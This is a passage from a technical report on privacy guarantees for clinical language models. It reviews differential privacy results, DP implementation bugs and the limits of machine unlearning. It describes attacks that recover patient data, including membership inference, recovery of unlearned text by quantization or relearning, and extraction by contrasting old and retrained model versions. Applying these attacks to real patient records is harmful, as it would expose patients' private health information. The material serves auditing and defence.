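| Artificial summaries | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |
| Distillation | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 |

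The best private score is 63% of the non-private one, but that ratio overstates how well the private model performed. It got 21.6% of the codes wrong, or roughly 11 of the 50 for each summary, compared with five for the non-private model. At an epsilon of 2, the best private model got about 17 of the 50 wrong.

Membership inference performed close to chance against all the private models, with AUCs between 0.485 and 0.512. But the same attack reached only 0.565 against the model trained without DP, so its failure against the private models is weak evidence that DP protected them. Dufour and Duncan also split the data by hospital admission, so a patient with two admissions could be among both the members and the non-members, which would make the two groups harder to tell apart.

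### Medical dialogue

*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) adapted an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model to de-identified doctor-patient conversations in three stages. Bhujel first trained the model to imitate doctors' replies, then trained a separate reward model to score those replies above inexpert ones, and finally trained the chat model to write replies that the reward model scored highly. Every stage used DP-SGD, and the total epsilon across the stages was 1, 3, 5 or 7. The guarantee covers one training example, but a long conversation can supply several.

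On PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, the model with an epsilon of 7 got 54.6% right. The same pipeline without DP got 63.6%, and the original chat model, with no medical fine-tuning, got 55.4%. The private model was strongly biased toward "yes". It was right on 95.3% of the questions whose answer was yes and on 4.6% of those whose answer was no.

Private training taught the model how doctors write. Its perplexity on their replies fell from 37.3 to 24.5, while training without DP reached 20.1. A panel of three language models also rated its answers above those of a non-private model. That comparison gave the private model an advantage, though, because the non-private one was trained only to imitate replies and skipped the reward stage.

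The leakage tests could not show whether DP helped. Six membership attacks had AUCs of 0.510 to 0.555 against the private models and 0.515 to 0.548 against the non-private ones. No model output any of the 25 canaries, including one model that Bhujel deliberately overfit with 20 passes through the data. Bhujel acknowledges that the non-private models also looked safe and says the DP guarantee is not a claim of regulatory compliance.

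### An attack that works without DP

Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) used a more sensitive test in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*. Their attack compares a fine-tuned model with the public model it started from, but only on the tokens that the fine-tuned model finds hardest to predict. If most of those tokens became more probable during fine-tuning, the text was probably in the training data.

GPT-2 was trained for three passes over 15,000 examples from a public dataset of augmented clinical notes. Each epsilon below gives the privacy guarantee for a single note, at a delta of $10^{-5}$.

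| Model | Attack AUC | Perplexity, training notes | Perplexity, other notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | not tested | 51.9 | 52.3 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 0.82 | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Epsilon 6.37 | 0.51 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| Epsilon 2.84 | 0.50 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| Epsilon 0.79 | 0.51 | 30.4 | 30.5 |
| Epsilon 0.22 | 0.50 | 33.1 | 33.2 |

This experiment provides better evidence than the other two because the attack clearly worked on the unprotected model. The private models still learned something about clinical writing, and they predicted new notes almost exactly as well as the notes they had trained on.

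Even so, the attack's results do not distinguish a strong guarantee from an empty one. In a separate run with an epsilon of 100, its AUC against a small Qwen model fell from 0.88 to 0.50. An epsilon of 100 allows probabilities to grow by a factor of $e^{100}$, which is no protection. Jawad and colleagues call that guarantee weak and treat the run as preliminary. If a hospital reported only the AUC of 0.50, readers could not tell whether its epsilon was 0.22 or 100.

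### Identifiers in privately generated notes

Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, reported what looks like a direct failure of differential privacy. They fine-tuned three models on 1,304 notes from i2b2-2014, a collection in which realistic invented identifiers replace the real ones. They extracted key phrases from each note, removed identifiers from the phrases, and asked the model to write a new note from them. An original note counted as affected if the new note contained one of its identifiers.

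| Model | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 |

These counts of affected notes are for the shorter of two prompt lengths. Sarkar and colleagues argue that the guarantee held but protected whole notes, while the leaks were of single words. That cannot be the full explanation, because a guarantee for a whole note also covers every name inside it. A name that appears in only one note therefore gets the same protection as the note.

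Some of the matches are better explained as guesses by the model. One patient worked at Alaska Air. The prompt included "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines", which it could have done without seeing the note. In another case, the model signed a letter "Martin Easterling, M.D." The prompt already contained the doctor's surname, Easterling, and Martin, the patient's surname, is also a common first name.

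If each identifier appeared in only one note, the guarantee implies a minimum number of lucky guesses. At an epsilon of 1, training on a note can multiply the chance of a match by at most 2.7, plus delta. Sarkar and colleagues set delta to 1/1,304, which allows one extra match across the whole collection. For Llama 3.1 to reach 27 matches, the expected number without training on the notes in question must have been at least 26/2.7, or about ten. The researchers did not give the same prompts to a model that had not trained on the notes, so nobody knows whether it was that high.

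Repeated identifiers could also explain the matches. The collection follows patients over time, so several notes can contain the same name or hospital. If an identifier appeared in four notes, its epsilon would rise from 1 to 4 and its delta would grow about 31-fold. Delta alone would then allow 31 matches, more than the 27 observed.

A weak privacy budget explains little of the Llama 3.1 result, since the count was about the same at an epsilon of 1 as without DP. GPT-2's count did fall with DP, from 49 to 15, which suggests that it had memorized some identifiers and that DP reduced this. But DP also made GPT-2 much worse at following the prompts. It covered about 5% of the requested topics, compared with 24% without DP, so it had fewer chances to produce a match.

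These results could have occurred with the DP guarantee intact, although they don't rule out a broken one. The way the notes were generated was flawed, however, because every prompt contained phrases from a real patient's note. The generated notes therefore have no DP guarantee, whatever the model's epsilon. When the researchers left identifiers in the prompts, the number of affected notes for Llama 3.1 at an epsilon of 1 rose from 27 to 293.

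Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the generated notes do not meet HIPAA's de-identification standard. Under Safe Harbor, it matters little whether the model memorized or guessed the name of a patient's employer if the name appears beside a close paraphrase of that patient's history. A hospital that releases generated notes should write its prompts without patient records and still check the output for identifiers.

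### Different leakage at the same epsilon

Epsilon is an upper limit on privacy loss, so two models with the same epsilon can leak very different amounts. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on profiles of fictional authors, varying the batch size, number of steps and learning rate while adjusting the noise to keep epsilon the same. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in performance. At an epsilon of 8, some of these models could name the genre of more than 80% of the authors, while others had learned almost none of the genres.

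Part of the reason is that the standard calculation of epsilon uses the amount of noise, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps, but not the learning rate. The learning rate had the largest effect on memorization in the researchers' statistical analysis. Developers commonly raise it to make a model more accurate, which leaves the reported epsilon unchanged.

Hu and colleagues conclude that epsilon cannot be used to certify a model. A regulator might test one model with an epsilon of 8, find little leakage, and approve every model with an epsilon of 8 or less. But a model with an epsilon of 4 and a higher learning rate might leak more than the one tested. The argument is sound for thresholds based on tests, but it doesn't apply to a threshold based on the mathematical limit, such as the maximum epsilon of 2.3 calculated earlier for the hospital's record-number clause,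 because that limit holds for every learning rate.

The 80% figure also needs context. The privacy guarantee applied only to individual examples, but the researchers had expanded this dataset fourfold by paraphrasing, so the same fact appeared in several examples. A genre is also much easier to guess than a record number.

Leakage also depends on which weights are trained. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked Pythia models adapted in four ways. At an epsilon of 8, the average membership AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.90, depending on the method and on how closely the new data resembled the model's original training data. LoRA was generally among the safest methods. In one comparison on computer code, LoRA and full fine-tuning produced equally good models, but the AUC was 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full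 fine-tuning.

Leakage was somewhat higher on average when the new data resembled the original training data (an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.73). This might concern a hospital that starts from a model already trained on clinical notes. However, the pattern reversed for models in which only the last layer was trained.

The attacker's resources made an even larger difference. Against one model with an epsilon of 8, an attack that used only the public base model for comparison had an AUC of 0.52. An attacker who had trained a similar model on similar data reached 0.98. Dufour and Duncan's near-chance results came from an attack without such a model, so an attacker who had one might do better against their models.

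Marek and colleagues recommend very small epsilons, such as values below 0.1. Some of their own results at 0.1 are puzzling, though. If chance alone decides which of two records a model trains on, an attacker who sees the model can pick the right one with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{1+e^{2\varepsilon}},$$

ignoring delta. The 2 converts the add-or-remove guarantee to replacement. At an epsilon of 0.1 this limits the expected AUC to about 0.55, yet full fine-tuning averaged 0.75 on data similar to the original training data. The members and non-members may have differed in some other way, or the attacker's comparison model may have trained on the non-members. Otherwise, the training did not provide the guarantee that the researchers calculated.

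### How a claimed guarantee can be false

A correct privacy proof does not help if the code does not implement the algorithm the proof covers. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited a published method that classified handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy at a claimed epsilon of 0.21. The method was a good candidate for an audit because it outperformed earlier ones by a factor of 30.

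They trained 100,000 models on the standard digit images and another 100,000 on the same images plus one mislabeled image. They guessed that a model had trained on the extra image if its loss on that image was below a threshold. The loss was below the threshold for 4.922% of the models that had trained on the extra image and 0.174% of those that had not. Allowing for chance, the true epsilon had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

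The error came from dividing by the batch size twice. The program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, which already divided each image's influence by 4,096, and then clipped the gradients. It divided by 4,096 again when it calculated how much noise to add, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The method's developers confirmed the error and began correcting it. Tramèr and colleagues found that the correct amount of noise made the model much less accurate. They also knew of two similar mistakes in other programs.

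A hospital cannot train 200,000 language models, but it can run the simple check recommended. If each of 1,000 notes may contribute at most 1 to a sum of gradients, the sum before noise should never exceed 1,000. The faulty program failed the equivalent test. The hospital can also check whether the lower bound on epsilon from its canaries exceeds the epsilon it claims, which would reveal an error.

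Errors like this are still common. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, ran DP programs on pairs of datasets that differed by one record, using the same random numbers both times, and looked for differences the programs had not accounted for. They found 13 privacy violations across 12 open-source libraries. One program used its privacy budget twice but counted it once, and another could set the noise to zero. The audit stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more.

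One of the affected libraries was Opacus, which Dufour and Duncan, Bhujel, and Jawad and colleagues all used. Its training function sets the expected batch size from the exact number of records, which should be secret when the guarantee covers adding or removing a record. Cebere and colleagues say this matters for small datasets but less for larger ones, so it probably had little effect on these experiments. A user had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier. The audit found no violations in JAX Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy.

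A more widespread problem is shuffling the notes when the calculation of epsilon assumes random sampling. Under random sampling, a note with a 1% chance of entering each of 100 batches has about a 37% chance of missing the whole pass, and this uncertainty helps to hide it. Shuffled training uses every note exactly once per pass. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the real guarantee can then be substantially weaker than the reported one. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to training with several passes and introduced a practical way to sample correctly at large scale.

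*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) reports that leading implementations often shuffle the data but publish the epsilon for random sampling, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large ones still prefer shuffling. Hu and colleagues also shuffled while reporting the epsilon for random sampling, and they disclosed it. They also tried up to 60 combinations of settings on the private data without counting the privacy lost by choosing among them. This is reasonable in a study of how models with the same nominal epsilon differ, but a hospital that did it would be attesting to an epsilon that its procedure does not support.

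### What a reviewer needs besides epsilon

A reviewer should be able to recalculate epsilon independently. To do this, the reviewer needs the training code, the library versions, and logs of every run on the patients' notes, including discarded runs. The logs should include how the program formed its batches and whether the gradients stayed within the clipping limit. The reviewer also needs the number of notes per patient, so that the calculation covers the patient with the most notes.

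Leakage tests need to include a comparison model trained the same way but without differential privacy (DP). If the attack fails on that model too, as it did in Bhujel's experiment, reviewers learn almost nothing about the private model from the test. The report should also state the learning rate, because a test of one model may not apply to another with the same epsilon but a different learning rate.

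Judging the usefulness of a model trained with DP requires comparing it with both the original model and one fine-tuned without DP. Jawad and colleagues found that a small Qwen model answered 57.4% of clinical knowledge questions correctly before fine-tuning and only 26.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic notes. Fine-tuning with DP at an epsilon of 100 lowered this to 21.5%, but most of the drop came from the fine-tuning itself.

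### Strong protection for each patient

The table shows the epsilon for a patient with ten notes, as in the example hospital, calculated by applying the simple multiplication rule to the smallest epsilon from each medical experiment.

| Experiment | Epsilon per example | Epsilon for ten | Usefulness with DP | Without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dufour and Duncan | 2 | 20 | F1 of 0.258 | 0.521 |
| Bhujel | 1 | 10 | 55.2% on PubMedQA | 63.6% |
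| Sarkar and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 1 | 10 | 21.9% of topics covered | 19.2% |
| Jawad and colleagues | 0.22 | 2.2 | Perplexity of 33.2 | 11.9 |

Only the last of these would give a patient with ten notes meaningful protection. With delta included, it would limit the chance that 1,000 answers reveal a record number to about 0.94%, just within the hospital's 1% limit. But it would fail the HIV clause, because an attacker's belief that a patient has HIV could rise from 1% to about 45%. For a patient with a single note, the same training would keep that belief to at most about 1.5%, which meets the clause if delta is ignored.

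But that model is GPT-2, and Jawad and colleagues tested only how well it predicts text at this setting, not how well it does medical tasks. Sarkar and colleagues did not test clinical usefulness either. Bhujel's model with an epsilon of 1 would give fairly good protection to a patient who contributed one example, but it answered medical questions no better than the original model. None of these experiments produced a model that was both demonstrably useful for clinical work and strongly private for patients with many notes.

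The example hospital has more notes than any of these researchers used, which helps offset the noise. But if it protects whole patients rather than individual notes, it has only 10,000 units of data, one per patient. It should first test the original model with the relevant chart in the prompt. If private fine-tuning does not improve on that, the hospital can use the original model, which was never trained on its patients' notes and so cannot have memorized them.

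## Claims that a record has been removed from a model

The example hospital may find out after training that it should not have used a patient's notes, or it may lose the right to keep using them. It could then be asked to attest that the model no longer holds anything it learned from that patient, which is a narrower claim than that the model will not leak. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on chosen records.

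### When a hospital has to remove a record

Under the GDPR, people can ask an organization to erase their personal data, for example after withdrawing the consent it relied on. The organization normally has one month to respond. Exceptions cover legal duties to keep records and some public health and research uses, so a European hospital might keep a patient's chart but lose its legal basis for training on it. If the weights contain personal data, the request may cover the model too. According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion, an authority that finds unlawful training can order a developer to erase the dataset or even the model.

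HIPAA gives patients no general right to erasure. They can see their records, ask for corrections and revoke a written authorization, but revoking it does not undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. The more relevant duty is in the contract between a hospital and a vendor that handles its PHI, which requires the vendor to return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if feasible. Otherwise the vendor must keep protecting the PHI and limit its use. If a model's weights count as PHI, the vendor would have to decide whether removing one hospital's notes from them is feasible.

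The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete whole models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app had collected from children without parental permission. The FTC's authority mainly covers for-profit companies, so such an order is more likely to be issued to a vendor than to a nonprofit hospital.

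### Retraining without the record

The most reliable method is to delete the patient's ten notes and repeat the fine-tuning from the public base model on the other 99,990. Researchers call this exact unlearning. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) says it takes too much computation to be practical for language models, which is usually true for a model trained from scratch.

The example hospital only has to repeat the fine-tuning. If a note averages 700 tokens, three passes cover about 210 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with eight billion weights needs about $10^{19}$ operations. A processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in about seven hours. Repeating the clinical tests and privacy audits on the new version would probably take longer.

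A hospital that expects frequent removal requests can prepare for them with sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training, which *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced.

1. Divide the 100,000 notes into 20 shards of 5,000, with each note in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without exchanging any updates between them.
3. Within each shard, add the notes in stages, for example ten slices of 500, and save the weights before each new slice.
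4. Send every query to all 20 models and combine their answers, for example by averaging the probabilities they give to each possible next token.

The cost of removing a patient depends on how the hospital divided the notes. If it kept each patient's ten notes together, it retrains one shard, which is 5% of the work. If it scattered the notes at random, the expected number of affected shards is

$$20\left(1-\left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{10}\right) \approx 8,$$

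or about 40% of the work.

Even with slicing, removing a patient takes an average of 70% of the shard's training time if every stage makes the same number of passes. Each stage trains on all the slices added so far, so the last stage is the longest. Removal takes 18% of the shard's training time when the patient's notes are all in the last slice, and all of it when they are in the first.

The savings also shrink when requests arrive together. Twenty patients leaving at once would affect about 13 of the 20 shards, even if each patient's notes were all in one shard. Retraining a patient's shard also does not remove mentions of that patient in other people's notes.

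SISA makes the model weaker and slower. Each of the 20 models learns from only a twentieth of the notes, and *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the result as an ensemble of weak learners. With LoRA, the hospital would need to store only 20 small adapters, but it would still have to run the model 20 times for every token.

### Certified removal

Some methods change the existing model and come with a proof that the result is close to retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, called this certified removal. Let $A(D)$ be the model trained on all the notes $D$, let $D_f$ be the notes to remove and $D_r$ the rest, and let $U$ be the removal procedure. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified if, for every choice of $D_f$ and every set $S$ of possible models,

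$$\Pr[U(A(D),D,D_f)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_r)\in S]+\delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped.

A formal definition of removal uses the differential privacy inequality to compare the model after removal with one that never trained on the notes. Retraining from scratch without the notes gives an epsilon of zero. A model trained with patient-level differential privacy already meets the definition for any single patient, at the epsilon and delta of its training, without any change by the hospital.

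Guo and colleagues built their method for linear classifiers with a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl. Removing a record moves the bottom of the bowl slightly. The method calculates a step toward the new bottom and uses random noise to hide the remaining error. A language model's loss is not convex, so the method's proof does not apply to language models. A few newer methods have proofs that do not need a convex loss.

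### Adjusting the weights

Most unlearning methods for language models have no proof. They start from the trained model and adjust it for a short time, usually in one of these ways:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the removed notes, making their words less probable. A common variant, gradient difference, also continues normal training on the remaining notes to limit the damage.
- KL minimization raises the loss on the removed notes too, but keeps the model's predictions on the remaining notes close to what they were.
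- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the removed text as a rejected answer and trains the model to give it less probability than the original model did.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal calculations for the removed text toward random values.

All of these methods make the model less likely to produce the removed text. This is a weaker goal than matching a model retrained without that text.

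To test unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created *TOFU*, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. A model can know these authors only from its fine-tuning, so any correct answer after unlearning may mean that the model has kept the information. None of the unlearning methods they tried was effective.

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods for removing training text from models with seven billion weights, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most methods made the models less likely to copy the text and less able to answer questions about it, but often made them worse in general. With all but one method, the models severely leaked the fact that they had trained on the removed text.

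Unlearning can go too far and reveal that a record was removed. A model that was never trained on a patient's notes can still predict them moderately well, because they resemble other patients' notes. If gradient ascent makes the notes much harder to predict than those of patients who were never in the training data, an attacker can tell that the hospital removed that patient's record.

### An audit of the methods with and without proofs

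In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) compared removal methods that have a valid proof with those that don't by estimating a lower bound on epsilon. To audit the methods without a valid proof, they chose half of 4,500 candidate images at random and trained an image classifier on that half along with the rest of the training data. They then applied a removal method to the chosen half and tried to tell from the final model which images had been in it.

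The lower bound was 79.5 for gradient ascent and 81.5 for continuing to train on the remaining images. The highest lower bound, 142.5, was for a method whose proof requires a convex loss. A vendor that advertised this method as certified would be citing a guarantee that does not cover its model. Two methods whose proofs did apply had very small lower bounds.

These numbers describe the removal of about 2,250 images together, so they don't show how exposed any one image was. Results also varied with the data, and the bound for gradient ascent was only 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare. One of the certified methods passed with a bound near zero even when its claimed epsilon was 100,000, so passing this audit, like passing a canary test, is weak evidence.

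### Recovering text that a model seemed to forget

A model may still contain a record after unlearning, even if it no longer outputs it. One way to check is to quantize the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's usefulness. On average, the unlearned models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before 4-bit quantization and 83% after it.

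The reason is that these methods change the weights very little. Quantization rounds each weight $w$ to a multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.52 to 0.53. With 4 bits the step is 0.1, so both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two values remain different. Zhang and colleagues found that larger changes to the weights resist rounding better, but they also risk making the model less useful.

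Light further training can also bring removed text back. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to remove ten invented authors from a small model. They then trained it briefly on questions about some of these invented authors' books and asked for the title of a book left out of that training. After shallow unlearning, the model gave the missing title more than 70% of the time. Deeper unlearning made recovery harder. In a similar test, a model produced the name "Hermione Granger" after further training on Harry Potter passages that did not contain it.

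*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which further training recovered over 88% of the removed knowledge. It also notes that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can undo unlearning by accident. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), similar sentence structure drives this recovery more than a shared topic. Clinical notes may therefore be vulnerable, because they follow templates. A partner hospital that fine-tuned the example hospital's model on its own discharge letters might restore a removed patient's record without knowing it.

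Newer methods pass some of these tests. *TULIP* (September 2026) withstands reworded questions and 8-bit quantization but weakens at 4 bits. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) showed no recovery on the Harry Potter books after 4-bit quantization. On news articles, the same quantization raised the model's score for answering questions about the removed text by 9.4 points, to 28.8.

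The strongest of these results is for *RepSelect* (2026), a method tested on hazardous biology. Quantization and further training on harmless text raised the probability of the removed answers by at most 0.1 points. Training on text closely related to the removed material was a stronger attack on every method compared. None of these tests used patient records, where the secret may be a single number in an otherwise ordinary note.

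A hospital can test whether quantization or further training recovers removed records, but it needs a control set. Either change can affect a model's answers generally, so more correct answers about removed patients don't by themselves prove recovery. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for models that handle both images and text, counts recovery only if a matched control set does not improve by a similar amount. The hospital should also test the exact version it deploys, since a result for the full-precision model may not hold for a compressed one.

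These attacks require compressing or retraining the model, which an outsider with a text-only interface cannot do. Approximate unlearning therefore protects patients better when outsiders have only that interface than when the model's weights are published.

### Unlearning tested on patient notes

Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *AMNESIA*, ran the largest test on medical text so far. They trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 8,820 de-identified patient notes from published case reports, then on questions and answers about each patient. They used four unlearning methods to try to make the model forget between 5% and 25% of the patients, and scored the results on two scales from 0 to 1, one for forgetting those patients and one for remembering the rest.

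When the patients to remove were chosen at random, RMU and SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO, left the model useful but barely changed its answers about those patients, with forgetting scores below 0.15. KL minimization scored above 0.9 for forgetting, but only because the model produced repeated words, and the model's usefulness fell to about zero. Gradient difference kept the model useful when removing up to 15% of patients, but the model's usefulness collapsed at 20%.

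Davoudi and colleagues also counted how many disease-related keywords appeared in answers about removed patients. For RMU and SimNPO, the weighted share was about 14% for factual questions and 25% for questions that required reasoning. Gradient difference had almost the same shares when removing 5% of patients, which casts doubt on its apparently balanced result. These figures include more than leakage, because some of the keywords came from the questions themselves. The main results also include no model retrained without the patients, which would show how many keywords a model repeats or guesses without having seen their records.

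As the number of removed cancer patients grew from 5% to 25% of the whole dataset, RMU and SimNPO made the model forget more, but they also damaged what it knew about cancer patients in general. The usefulness score for the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 to 0.37, while the score for patients with other diseases stayed at 0.90 or above. If many patients with the same disease withdraw, a hospital's model could therefore become worse for similar patients who never asked to leave.

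Removal is hard to verify when the training data still includes many patients similar to the one removed. *REMEDI* (2026), a benchmark built on hospital records from MIMIC-III, includes this case. A model that still predicts the right disease for the removed patient may retain information from that patient's record, or it may have learned the pattern from the others. Only a comparison with a model retrained without the record can distinguish these explanations.

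Other clinical results concern a different kind of removal, in which a model stops predicting a whole class. In *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning*, Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues (2026) reduced a clinical model's F1 score on one class to 0.0004 by changing only 0.19% of its weights. They did not change the main layers, so anything those layers had memorized about a patient would still be there. A vendor could truthfully report near-complete forgetting in this sense without having removed anyone's record.

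Davoudi and colleagues warn that treating any of the methods they tested as fulfilling an erasure request would create a false sense of compliance. Their results support that warning, and the example hospital could instead retrain its model, which would take only hours.

### Why removal is hard to verify

A hospital could not prove that it had removed a patient's notes from a model just by handing over the new weights. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out that each training step depends on the average gradient of a batch, and that different batches can have almost the same average. Training with or without a particular record can therefore produce the same weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only whether the developer ran a suitable removal procedure.

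This rules out proof from the weights, but the model's behavior can be strong evidence against a claim of removal. If the new version gives the patient's random six-digit record number on the first attempt, it very likely learned from a note containing that number.

An auditor can check the removal procedure by repeating some of the steps in a log of the training run, which includes the saved weights, the batch and the settings for each step. The results rarely match the log exactly, because different hardware adds numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. The auditor therefore has to allow a small error, and Thudi and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could try to use that allowance to pass off a false log.

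Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that the errors in such forged logs were often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding errors, so an auditor who set a strict error limit would detect the forgeries. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that the chance of finding a suitable substitute record at random is extremely small unless someone has engineered the data.

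No check is secure against every dishonest provider. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, found that providers of image classifiers could pass both main types of verification while keeping information from the data they were supposed to remove. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of removal that are designed to resist forgery and do not reveal the training data.

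An honest mistake is probably a bigger risk for a hospital than fraud. Staff may retrain the main model but forget a backup adapter, a copy at a partner hospital or a smaller model trained on the old one's output. They may also miss notes filed under a relative's name. The hospital's statement should therefore describe what it did:

> On 3 March 2027 the hospital deleted the ten notes filed under this patient's record number from its training data. It fine-tuned version 1.1 from the public base model on the remaining 99,990 notes. It withdrew version 1.0 and deleted all copies under its control. It did not search other patients' notes for mentions of this patient.

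An auditor can compare each sentence with logs and files. The statement "version 1.1 has forgotten the patient" would be harder to check and easier to misunderstand.

### When the earlier model is still available

Exact retraining protects the removed patient only if nobody kept the old model. Someone who did can attack it directly, or compare it with the new one to see what changed. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that the comparison makes extraction easier. Their attack takes the new model's probability for each possible next token, $p_{\text{new}}$, and exaggerates the difference from the old model's probability, $p_{\text{old}}$:

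$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}}-\log p_{\text{new}}).$$

With a $w$ above 1, the attack favors tokens that the old model found more likely than the new one does.

Suppose the old model gave each correct digit of a six-digit record number a probability of 30%, and the new model gives every digit 10%. The old model alone would produce the whole number about once in 1,400 answers. With $w = 2$, the probability of each correct digit rises to about 62%, and the whole number appears about once in 17 answers.

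Wu and colleagues tested the attack on synthetic patient notes, assuming the attacker might know a patient's name, birth date and visit date. The new model, retrained without the removed notes, reproduced none of their text exactly. The old model reproduced 14%, and an attacker comparing the two models recovered 21%. Most of the risk therefore came from the old model, and the retraining increased it by half. With a small model trained on news articles, the comparison raised exact recovery from 10.1% to 22.4%.

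The attack targets patients who withdrew their records. Both versions of the model were trained on the notes of the patients who stayed, so comparing the versions reveals much less about them. A patient who withdraws because she fears exposure could therefore become easier to expose than if she had stayed.

Two defenses gave limited help. Adding unrelated text during retraining, up to ten times as much as was removed, reduced recovery of the removed text only slightly. Adding noise to the training steps could reduce recovery to roughly what was possible with the old model alone, but that much noise left the new model barely better than one that had never been fine-tuned.

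Access matters more than either defense. The attack requires token probabilities from both versions, although an attacker could have saved the old version's probabilities before the removal. If the example hospital lets users see only the model's text and withdraws version 1.0 when it releases version 1.1, comparing the two versions becomes much harder. If it has published the weights, it cannot recall them, and a removal request can no longer fully protect the patient. The hospital should tell patients this before it publishes a model trained on their notes.

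### Removing one record and preventing leaks

Correctly removing one patient's record is not evidence that the model will keep the other 9,999 patients' records private. The hospital could honor every removal request it receives and still operate a model that reveals hundreds of record numbers.

With SISA, removing a patient's record takes little compute, but patients who don't request removal may still be exposed. Suppose one of the 20 models has memorized a patient's record number perfectly and the other 19 know nothing about it. When the hospital averages their predictions, each correct digit has a probability of 14.5% and each wrong one 9.5%. Random sampling would produce the whole number about nine times in a million, which is just within the limit of 1 in 100,000 per answer. But an interface that always picks the most probable digit would produce it every time.

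Removal is more useful as a remedy once the hospital has found a leak. If an audit shows that version 1.0 reveals the record numbers of 12 patients, the hospital should first suspend the interface or block those numbers from its output. Approximate unlearning could be another temporary barrier, since users of a text-only interface cannot undo it by retraining or compressing the model. The hospital can then delete the numbers from its training data and retrain. It can keep the rest of the 12 patients' notes if the medical content is not the problem.

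Afterward, the hospital should repeat the original attack on the 12 patients and compare the results with those for patients the model never trained on. It should also audit the other patients again, because whatever exposed those 12, such as a form that prints the record number on every page, probably affects others whom the audit missed. If repeated record numbers did expose others, the hospital should delete them from everyone's notes.

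Retraining stops the new model from making the same disclosure, but it cannot undo a disclosure the old one has already made. The hospital would still have to assess whether that disclosure was a breach under HIPAA and, if it was, notify the patients.

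## Who can check the evidence and sign for it

The example hospital could sign its own attestation. It could also pay a HIPAA expert or an independent auditor to examine the evidence, and a regulator could decide to test the model. A partner hospital that relies on the attestation needs to know what the signer was able to see and what the signer stands to lose if it is wrong.

| Signer | Access needed | Incentive | Liability for a false statement |
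|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or vendor | Already has everything | Wants the model approved | To regulators, and to customers under contract |
| HIPAA expert | The notes or the model, and details of who will use it | The hospital pays the fee | Mostly stays with the hospital |
| Independent auditor | Depends on the claim, from the interface alone to the full training logs | Usually wants the hospital's repeat business | Depends on the audit contract |
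| Regulator | The model and the patient records, to run its own test | No fee from the hospital, but limited staff | The hospital stays responsible for its model |

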